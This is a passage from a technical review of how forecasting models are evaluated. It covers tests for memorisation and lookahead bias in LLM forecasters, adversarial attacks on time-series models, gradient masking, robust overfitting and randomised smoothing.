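A forecaster that doesn't replay its training data still may not have learned the system. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) point out in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* that a network with a small test error can still get a chaotic system's long-run statistics wrong, including the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate.

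A forecasting model might copy from its own input instead of recalling its training data. *Noise Titration* (2026) found that foundation models had errors 10 to 100 times larger than a competing model's on chaotic systems. The paper considers this consistent with "context parroting", in which a model finds an earlier part of the input that resembles the most recent values and repeats what came after it. Altering that earlier part would spoil the forecast even if the model remembered nothing from training.

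### The 2019 test for a reused test set

Werpachowski and colleagues designed their reweighting test, introduced earlier, for image classifiers evaluated on test sets that researchers had reused for years. Its attack moves each correctly classified image by up to five pixels, choosing the shift that produces the most confident error. If no shift causes an error, it leaves the image unchanged.

Several images may end up as the same altered image. If the attack moves $n$ images onto one that the classifier already got wrong, or onto a new position where it errs, an error there counts only

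$$h = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Suppose four equally likely images are shifted copies of one another, and the classifier gets one of them wrong, so its true error is 25%. The attack shifts the other three to match the misclassified one. Each of the four then counts as a quarter of an error, so the weighted error is 25% whichever of them the test set contains. If someone has adjusted the classifier until it gets every test image right, the test set contains only the three it classifies correctly. The ordinary error is then 0%, but the weighted error is still 25%.

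The final step is to decide whether such a gap could be chance. For each image, the tester subtracts the ordinary error from the weighted one. Under independence these differences average zero, so the tester rejects it at significance level $p$ if the average difference $\bar{T}$ satisfies

$$|\bar{T}| > \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}^2\ln(3/p)}{m}} + \frac{3U\ln(3/p)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the variance of the differences, and $U$ is the range they can cover, which is 1.5 for this attack. With 10,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a 5% significance level, the gap has to exceed 0.76 percentage points.

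#### What the test detected

Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, using a classifier they had deliberately trained on half of its test set. The test detected the dependence almost every time when the perturbation had a Euclidean length between 10 and 50 (each input had a standard deviation of about 22). Smaller perturbations changed too few answers, and larger ones produced points so improbable that their weights were close to zero. The unweighted error under attack varied widely with the perturbation size, whether or not the classifier depended on the test set.

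The near-certain detection on ImageNet training data, mentioned earlier, used the VGG16 classifier and all 1.27 million images. Random shifts of the same images detected nothing. On the test set, the p-value was 0.96 for VGG16 and 1 for ResNet-50, even after the researchers combined 120 training runs of ResNet-50. This is only weak evidence that the classifiers were not overfitted to the test set, because the method also failed to detect dependence on the training set when it used a similar number of training images.

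#### Adapting it to forecasts

The method was developed for image classification, and several parts would have to change for forecasting. Forecasts are almost never exactly right, so the tester would need to define an error, for example as missing demand by more than 500 megawatts. The tester would also need to know the outcome for each altered window, or at least the distribution of outcomes, and estimate how probable the window is compared with the original. It is reasonable to assume that shifting a photograph by a few pixels makes no difference, but shifting a day of electricity demand by a few hours would put the evening peak in the middle of the night.

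The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. The 4,380 hourly windows discussed earlier were equivalent to only about 112 independent ones. With $m = 112$ and the same standard deviation, the smallest detectable gap rises from 0.76 to about 22 percentage points. A forecasting version would therefore need many years of data, or many series that don't share the same weather and holidays.

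### Changing dates, names and facts

A language model asked to forecast interest rates as if it were 2007 was probably trained on text about the financial crisis that followed. Economists call the resulting advantage lookahead bias. To detect it, a tester can change details that identify the period and check whether the forecast changes.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave three open-weight models the latest figures for the US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for forecasts a year ahead. They used two prompts that differed only in the date. One gave the true date, such as May 2005, and the other presented the same figures as if they came from around February 2030. Both prompts included an instruction to ignore all knowledge of the world after May 2002. If a model followed this instruction and its forecasts did not depend on the date for any other reason,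 both prompts should produce the same spread of forecasts.

They did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. They then compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative probabilities, and none of the models passed.

Given the true date in 2005, Kimi-K2 correctly forecast an interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006. Its explanation was that the central bank would probably raise the rate by a quarter of a point at each of eight meetings. This answer alone doesn't show whether the model reached 5.0% by reasoning or reproduced a memorised figure and added a plausible explanation.

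A difference between the two distributions doesn't prove lookahead bias either, because a sensible forecaster might respond to the date itself when the gap between the cutoff and the forecast grows from three years to nearly 28. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, so that little later information could leak into the forecasts. They then varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts still changed somewhat, but mostly by less than between real and fake dates, which makes lookahead bias the more likely explanation for the main result.

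The model may also misread the instruction and treat the forecast date as the cutoff. A second version of the test removes this confusion by making the two dates the same. But a model can fail this version by using background knowledge from just before the forecast date, which a real forecaster would have had. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference in any direction, so it would help to check whether giving the true date moves the forecasts towards what happened.

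Moving a date by a few days would probably not stop a model from recognising an episode it has memorised, because its memory of the date may be just as imprecise. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study in which language models sometimes misremembered economic release dates by several days.

Hiding names can fail for a similar reason. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes replacing "Tesla" and its stock symbol with numbered placeholders, but leaving the date and a summary of recent prices in the prompt, from which a model might recognise the company. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites research by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither hiding names nor instructing the model prevented it from recalling past economic values. So a model may still be relying on memory even if its forecast doesn't change when the name does.

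#### Forecasts that fail to follow the facts

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o on ten stocks, using 30 dates per stock, all before the model's training cutoff. They removed or rewrote news, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents were repeating what they had memorised.

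On this reading, memorisation makes a model respond too little to perturbations, whereas under the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis it makes the model respond too much. Both can happen, because a perturbation may either disrupt the model's recall of a memorised episode or leave it intact, in which case the forecast does not reflect the change.

However, high agreement can also arise without memorisation. If an agent answered "buy" 90% of the time and "sell" 10% of the time, whatever the input, two of its answers would match 82% of the time. With an 80/20 split, they would match 68% of the time. These figures are close to the highest and lowest in the study. Repeating the test on dates after the training cutoff would show how often the agents ignore altered facts when they can't have memorised the outcome.

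Li and colleagues compared the agents' profits before and after the cutoff on unaltered data. They chose two half-years with similar market returns, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. This fits the memory explanation, but they compared only one period on each side of the cutoff, so other differences between the two markets could account for some of the fall.

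They also asked three language models 2,000 direct questions about past markets, such as what NVIDIA's closing price was on a particular day. Average accuracy was between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question. This is strong evidence that the models remember these facts, but not that the agents use them when forecasting. To test for such use, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* measures how confidently a model answers such a question about each outcome, then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate where it appears to remember more.

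### Unfamiliar inputs and matched controls

Memorisation may not be the cause when accuracy falls after an alteration, because the altered input may be unlike anything the model has learned to handle. For example, if a random walk replaces the price history, the prices no longer match the accompanying news, and a model that had learned to use both could do worse even if it had memorised nothing.

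The tester can separate the two explanations with the four-error comparison, making the same alteration to training weeks and to comparable unseen weeks. The invented errors below show three possible results for an electricity forecasting model when the alterations should leave the correct forecast unchanged.

| | Training weeks, original | Training weeks, altered | Unseen weeks, original | Unseen weeks, altered |
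|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that the alteration disrupts | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| No memory, but an unfamiliar alteration | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Memory that survives the alteration | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The forecaster with no memory of its training weeks has the largest rise in error, 0.20, and the rise is the same on training and unseen weeks. When the alteration disrupts memory, the error rises by 0.14 on training weeks and 0.04 on unseen ones, and the model's advantage on training weeks disappears. In the last row, the error rises only on unseen weeks, so a tester who looked only at training weeks would think this forecaster was the most stable of the three.

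The comparison works only if the training and unseen weeks are equally predictable, because predictable data can look memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that the language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as endings of passages in its training data. It could not have memorised the passages outside its training data, so roughly a quarter of its apparent recall came from predictable wording. Electricity demand follows regular daily and weekly cycles, so a forecaster can also reproduce much of a training week without remembering it.

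For a small forecaster, the tester can remove this problem by training two copies, one on the odd-numbered months and the other on the even-numbered months, with gaps between the months. Each month is then training data for one copy and unseen by the other. The tester applies the same alterations to both, over several random seeds, and compares their errors on the same months, so differences in difficulty between months cancel out.

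It also helps to know what memorisation looks like in the architecture under test. In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) tested for memorisation by scrambling 5% or 10% of the pixels in a network's training images and training simple classifiers on the network's internal features, using randomly shuffled labels. Because the labels had no real pattern to learn, accuracy above chance on the scrambled images meant that the features still identified individual images.

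Someone testing a forecasting model could adapt the idea by training a copy of it on windows paired with the wrong outcomes. If the copy fits these pairs, it must have memorised them. Perturbing its training windows then shows whether memorised predictions in this kind of model break down abruptly, degrade gradually or persist.

Retraining a large pretrained model is usually impossible, so the tester needs material newer than its training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further by asking about economic figures that don't yet exist when the model answers, so the model can't have memorised them. But lower accuracy on these questions than on older ones may only mean that the economy has become harder to forecast.

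*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids comparing different periods by training a series of language models, each only on text up to a given year. Two versions can then judge the same headlines, one trained on text from before the headlines appeared and one on text that includes later years. A regression tests whether the later version adds anything to the prediction of stock returns $r$:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 s^f_{i,t} + \beta_2\,(s^b_{i,t} - s^f_{i,t}) + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

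Here $s^f$ is the earlier version's score for stock $i$, $s^b$ is the later version's, and $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ allow for differences between stocks and between dates. A positive $\beta_2$ means the later version predicts returns better than the earlier one alone. The paper attributes this to knowledge of the future and argues that better training data are unlikely to explain it. But training a separate model for every year is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones, so they may memorise less.

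## Models that look stable only against a particular attack

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. It can make a forecaster stable, but it can also produce one that resists only the attack used in training, or that resists attacks only on the training windows.

The attack has to be rerun after every parameter update. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten gradient calculations to every training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. This makes the single-step FGSM tempting.

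Training against an attack reduces only the forecast shifts that the attack produces, so the choice of attack matters. Suppose a modeller trains the earlier three-weight forecaster against a single pattern. The pattern raises the latest reading by 0.1, lowers the one before by 0.1 and raises the oldest by 0.1, or does the reverse. It shifts the forecast by $0.1 \times |3 + 4c|$, so training pushes $c$ towards −0.75. At that value the weights are 1.25, 0.5 and −0.75, and the pattern has no effect. But raising the two latest readings by 0.1 and lowering the oldest by 0.1 still shifts the forecast by 0.25. This forecaster would look perfectly stable in a test that used only the training pattern.

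### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained image classifiers against PGD and tracked their error on attacked test images throughout training. For CIFAR-10, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter adjustments, after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the error on attacked test images fell to its lowest point, 43.2%. It rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling.

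The same thing happened on every data set tested. The table compares the lowest test error under attack during training with the error under attack at the end of training.

| Data set | Attacked error, best epoch | Attacked error, end | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
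| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three data sets, the clean test error fell slightly while the error under attack rose by 7 to 8 points. A modeller who watched only the clean test error would have kept training. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because the error under attack varied by about 9 points over the last few epochs.

Network size doesn't explain the effect, because error under attack rose late in training at every size tested, though it was generally lower in larger networks.

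### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to save copies of the model during training and keep the one with the lowest attacked error on validation data. When Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation, the chosen copy had an attacked test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the copy that did best on the test set.

Other remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalties on the weights gave errors under attack of 53.0% and 55.2%, and two ways of altering the training images gave 48.8% and 49.1%. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement, to 40.2%. Some of that improvement may be luck, because 40.2% is the lowest test error of any epoch and the error varied a lot between epochs.

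Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances error on clean and attacked inputs, had a reported error of 43.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack. Training methods are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same stopping rule.

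All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and there is little direct evidence for forecasters. The nearest regression result is from Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that a model trained adversarially with small perturbations still fitted the noise in its training data exactly. But that result describes the finished model, while robust overfitting is a change during training.

Forecasting models may well be more prone to it, because their windows overlap and their errors are correlated. With the correlation assumed earlier for hourly demand, 1,000 validation windows are equivalent to only about 26 independent ones. A modeller would need a much longer validation period to choose a stopping point as reliably as Rice and colleagues did, and a separate later period for the final test.

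### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM tests only one perturbation, at the maximum allowed size, so a nonlinear model can withstand it and still fail under a smaller one. Suppose an attack may raise a reading by up to 0.1, and the forecast error is zero when the reading rises by 0.1 but large when it rises by 0.05. FGSM misses this error, but PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches the peak near 0.05.

Rice and colleagues ran into catastrophic overfitting, the abrupt loss of resistance to PGD during training, when they used an FGSM step of 10/255. Reducing the step to 7/255 avoided it, but robust overfitting still occurred, with the error under attack rising from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training.

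Running PGD on a single batch of training data is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting. In the four-error comparison, switching from FGSM to PGD raises a catastrophically overfitted model's attacked error on both training and held-out windows, whereas a model with robust overfitting has a high attacked error only on held-out windows.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which a model looks stable because its gradients don't lead the attack to the damaging perturbations that exist. Masking can also arise without adversarial training. Suppose a forecasting model rounds every reading to the nearest 100 megawatts. A tiny change to a reading of 12,340 doesn't change the forecast, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the reading by 20 makes it round to 12,400 instead of 12,300, and the model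 then responds to a change of 100 megawatts.

This problem has a long history in image classification. Rice and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences relied on masked gradients and failed against better attacks.

The clearest warning sign is that a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget. The white-box attack has more information because it uses the model's gradients, so it should do at least as well if those gradients are useful and the attack's settings are reasonable.

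Another possible sign is that extra PGD steps don't increase the damage. This is normal once the attack has found a maximum, so it is suspicious only if another attack does more damage, or if one step does more than many. Even then, the attack's settings may be the cause. In the study of unified perturbations, FGSM did more damage than PGD, probably because PGD's ten short steps often couldn't reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

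A tester should also be suspicious when a larger perturbation budget doesn't make the forecasts worse. Larger perturbations can shift most models' forecasts further, but not those of a model that always predicts the same value or a recurrent network that has reached the limit of its output range.

To find out whether masking is the cause, the tester can first rerun PGD with larger steps and more random starts. The tester can learn more by starting PGD from the perturbation the black-box attack found. If PGD then increases the damage, the gradients are useful there and the original starting point was probably the problem. The tester can also estimate the gradient by changing each reading by a noticeable amount and measuring how the loss changes. This estimate detects jumps that the exact gradient misses.

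### TimeMoE

Among the six foundation models that Zhang and colleagues tested, TimeMoE showed the clearest warning sign. It is a mixture of experts, in which a small gating network sends each part of the input to a few of many subnetworks. SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, raised TimeMoE's error more than PGD did on all eight data sets. The table gives the relative rise in error.

| Data set | PGD | SimBA |
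|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (Loop Seattle) | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Cloud computing (BizITObs) | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Electricity use | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Electrical transformers (ETT1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Retail sales | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Weather (Jena) | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Solar power | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| US births | 0.81 | 1.60 |

On average, the rise under SimBA was 2.5 times the rise under PGD. For the other three models with usable gradients, PGD did more damage than SimBA in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was a comparison on Moirai, where the difference was small.

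The choice of attack also changes how TimeMoE compares with other models. Under PGD, its error rose the least of the four models on five of the eight data sets. Under SimBA, its error rose more than UniTS's on all eight and more than Moirai's on seven. A buyer who saw only the PGD results might choose TimeMoE for its stability.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gating network disrupts the gradients, but they didn't test this. A simplified example shows how it could happen. Suppose a forecaster uses expert A when the latest reading is below 12,400 megawatts and expert B when it is above, and B's forecasts are 500 megawatts higher. The latest reading is 12,380, and expert A's forecast falls slightly as the reading rises. An attack that follows the gradient to raise the forecast will lower the reading and gain a few megawatts. Raising the reading by 50 megawatts instead would switch the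 forecaster to B and raise the forecast by nearly 500.

The attack settings could also explain part of the difference. PGD always took 300 steps of 0.05, but Zhang and colleagues scaled the budget by the variance of each window. A single step would exceed a budget of 0.01, while all 300 steps together would cover only 15 of a budget of 1,000. However, PGD used the same steps on TimesFM and raised its error at least fifteenfold, so any such problem would have to affect TimeMoE much more. Zhang and colleagues don't say where PGD started or whether they restarted it.

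The two attacks may not have used equal budgets either. The published formula for PGD brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it, but SimBA's has no such step. Larger changes would have helped SimBA against every model, though, and it consistently outperformed PGD only on TimeMoE.

Both attacks also push the forecast away from the model's original forecast rather than from the actual outcome, so PGD could have moved TimeMoE's forecasts further than SimBA did and still raised the error less. Comparing how far each attack moved the forecasts would show whether this happened.

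Masking is a plausible explanation, and a tester could check it with the released model. Whatever the cause, PGD missed perturbations that damage TimeMoE's forecasts, so TimeMoE's low scores under PGD are poor evidence that it is stable.

### An attack that rescales the input

A simple attack also did more damage than PGD in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, but masking probably doesn't explain it. The target was Spacetime, a state-space forecaster that predicted 12 values from the previous 84. Each attack had to avoid triggering an alarm, rather than stay within a fixed limit on perturbation size. One type of alarm went off when the forecast error was too large, and the other when a separate neural network couldn't reconstruct the input accurately.

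The study's data-driven attack (DDA) multiplies the whole input window by one number. It needs no access to the model, but it does need the true future values and the alarm threshold $A$. For an accurate forecaster, the formula is roughly

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x}\left(1 \pm \frac{A}{\|\mathbf{y}\|_2}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ contains the true future values. Suppose a customer will use 300 kilowatts in each of the next 12 hours and the threshold is 400, as in the study's electricity test. The Euclidean length of $\mathbf{y}$ is about 1,039, so the attack multiplies every reading by about 1.38. A forecaster that follows the level of its input then predicts 415 kilowatts, and the error lands at the alarm threshold.

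The table gives the mean absolute errors on three other data sets. PGD and DDA faced the same alarm.

| Data | Clean | PGD | DDA | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 | 1 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 | 10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 | 4,500 |

Attacks that raise the same alarm can perturb the input by different amounts, and the study doesn't report those amounts. PGD seems to have barely altered the input on the births data, where it raised the error by 0.1%. Each PGD step has a fixed Euclidean length. If that length was 0.01, as in the main electricity experiments, a hundred steps would change the input by at most 1, while the typical forecast error on the births data is 379 births. On the electricity data, DDA's errors were in the range of those from PGD with step sizes of 0.00001 and 0.01.

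The river data are hard to interpret because the error under PGD is lower than the clean error, and the average clean error is already above the alarm threshold.

More importantly, a good forecast should normally follow a change of scale, rising by about 38% if every reading really were 38% higher. Even a forecaster that only repeats the last reading would be just as vulnerable to DDA. The larger errors therefore mostly reflect how large an error the alarm allows, and aren't evidence of overfitting or masked gradients.

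For a linear version of Spacetime, the study shows that a tester can calculate the worst case without any attack. If the matrix $H$ turns the input window into the forecast, the largest possible shift is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|H\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\,\sigma_{\max}(H)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $H$, the most that it can stretch any input. For a smooth nonlinear forecaster, the input Jacobian can take the place of $H$ when $\epsilon$ is small. If PGD finds much less damage than this predicts, the attack needs better settings.

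#### What adversarial fine-tuning changed

The study also trained its forecasters further on attacked inputs, a step called adversarial fine-tuning. It compared the forecasters before and after fine-tuning with the reconstruction alarm, keeping the attack size the same.

| Data | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after | Rise, before | Rise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
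| Road traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.0572 | 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 | 1.44 | 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Error under attack fell on all three data sets, but only the traffic model became noticeably less sensitive. The births model's error under attack fell almost entirely because its clean forecasts got better. The river model's clean forecasts improved a lot, but the damage from the attack nearly doubled.

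The study suggests that clean accuracy improved because fine-tuning reduced overfitting. That may be right, but the extra training alone could also explain the improvement. A control model given the same amount of extra training on unaltered data would help separate the two explanations.

On the electricity data, the study reports that fine-tuning with the reconstruction alarm gave a model about 10% more robust than ordinary adversarial training with a limit on the input change. This figure comes from dividing each model's attacked error by the size of the attack, which gives 0.35 for the first model and 0.39 for the second. But the attacked error includes the clean error, which adds less to the ratio when the attack is larger, and the attack on the first model was 60% larger. Dividing only the rise in error by the size of the attack gives 0.28 and 0.27, so the first model has no advantage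 on this measure.

DDA could have tested the models against an attack not used in training. But the study reports DDA errors only for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether resistance to PGD carried over to DDA.

### Defences for wireless traffic

*Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier defence for an LSTM that forecasts wireless traffic, tested under perturbations of 10% to 40% of the traffic range. In the best version, a classifier detects altered windows, a denoiser tries to remove the perturbation, and an ordinary forecaster then makes the prediction. The paper reports that this system kept up to 92% of the original forecaster's performance on clean data. Its mean squared error was up to 2.7 times lower than that of adversarially trained models on clean data and 2.5 times lower on perturbed data.

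Their way of generating training attacks could cause the model to overfit to an attack. They computed the perturbations on a separate, undefended forecaster, reasoning that attacks on a model in adversarial training become less effective as the model learns to resist them. But a perturbation that badly damages the undefended model may be far from the worst one for the model in training. In the opening example, the pattern that moves the forecaster with $c = 1$ the most has no effect on the one with $c = -0.75$, which has a different weak direction.

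Extra components also give an attacker more to exploit. An attacker who knows the whole system can look for a perturbation that the classifier misses or that the denoiser makes worse. Rice and colleagues list detectors of adversarial images among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated. A fair test therefore has to attack the classifier, denoiser and forecaster together. It should also include kinds of attack not used in training, such as attacks that make consistent changes across overlapping windows, attacks that can change only a limited number of readings, or SimBA.

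### Randomised smoothing

No list of attacks is complete, so a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a given size would be better. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* obtains one with randomised smoothing. The forecaster adds fresh Gaussian noise to the whole input window, draws one possible future, and repeats this many times. These futures form the smoothed forecast. The method also works on an already trained forecaster.

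The guarantee limits how far this forecast distribution can move:

$$W_1\big(g(\mathbf{x}),\, g(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\big) \le C\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the smoothed forecaster at one forecast step, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. The constant $C$ depends on the amount of noise and on how often the original forecaster produces extreme values. A single $C$ works for all inputs only if the mean and variance of that forecaster's output stay within fixed limits.

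For small perturbations, the study gives a formula for $C$ that depends on the current forecast. If the smoothed forecast is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and the added noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to $C = s/\sigma$. With $s$ at 1,000 megawatts and $\sigma$ at 500, $C$ is 2. An attack that changes each of 23 readings by 50 megawatts has a Euclidean length of about 240, so it can move the forecast by at most about $2 \times 240 = 480$ megawatts.

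Smoothing does not reduce the sensitivity of a linear forecaster. For the overfitted three-weight forecaster with $c = 5$, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the forecasts a standard deviation of 1.40, so $C$ is 14, the Euclidean length of the weights. The attack still moves the average forecast by 2.3, and smoothing only makes the forecast more uncertain. Smoothing helps when the response has sharp jumps, like those caused by rounding or by switching between experts, because averaging over noisy inputs turns a jump into a slope.

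Smoothing can certify a radius within which an image classifier's predicted class won't change. For a forecast, it can only limit how far the output moves, and that limit grows with the size of the attack. The guarantee therefore covers stronger attacks only if their perturbations stay within the Euclidean length the tester has chosen, and larger ones may do more harm. It also doesn't cover accuracy, since a model that always gives the same forecast would satisfy it perfectly.

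#### Smoothing and noise in training

The study tested smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent network that produces probability forecasts. It also trained some models on data with random noise of about 10% added to every reading. The table gives errors for exchange rates at the first forecast step, as a share of the total value of the outcomes.

| Attack size | Ordinary | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
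|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| 1.0 | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.124 |

An attack of size 0.2 can change one reading by 20% or all 120 readings by about 1.8% each. Against attacks of that size, smoothing reduced the error by 16% and training with noise reduced it by 72%, but the theoretical guarantee covers only smoothing. Much of the measured improvement therefore came from training with noise, and it is uncertain how large that improvement would be against other attacks.

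Training with noise also tended to improve accuracy on clean data over the whole forecast horizon. The error fell from 0.024 to 0.018 for exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 for traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 for electricity. These are averages of ten training runs, and each difference is about two standard errors, so the evidence is moderate.

At the first step of the exchange-rate forecasts, however, clean error rose from 0.008 to 0.013. Exchange rates usually move by much less than 10% from one day to the next, so the latest rate predicts the next one very well. Training with 10% noise probably made the model rely less on the latest rate.

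The better accuracy over the full horizon could mean that the ordinary models had overfitted, since random noise in training acts much like a penalty on large weights. But the study added noise to the outcomes as well as the inputs, which may have affected training in other ways. Comparing the models' errors on the unperturbed training windows would help. If training with noise raised these errors but lowered the held-out errors, the ordinary models had most likely overfitted.
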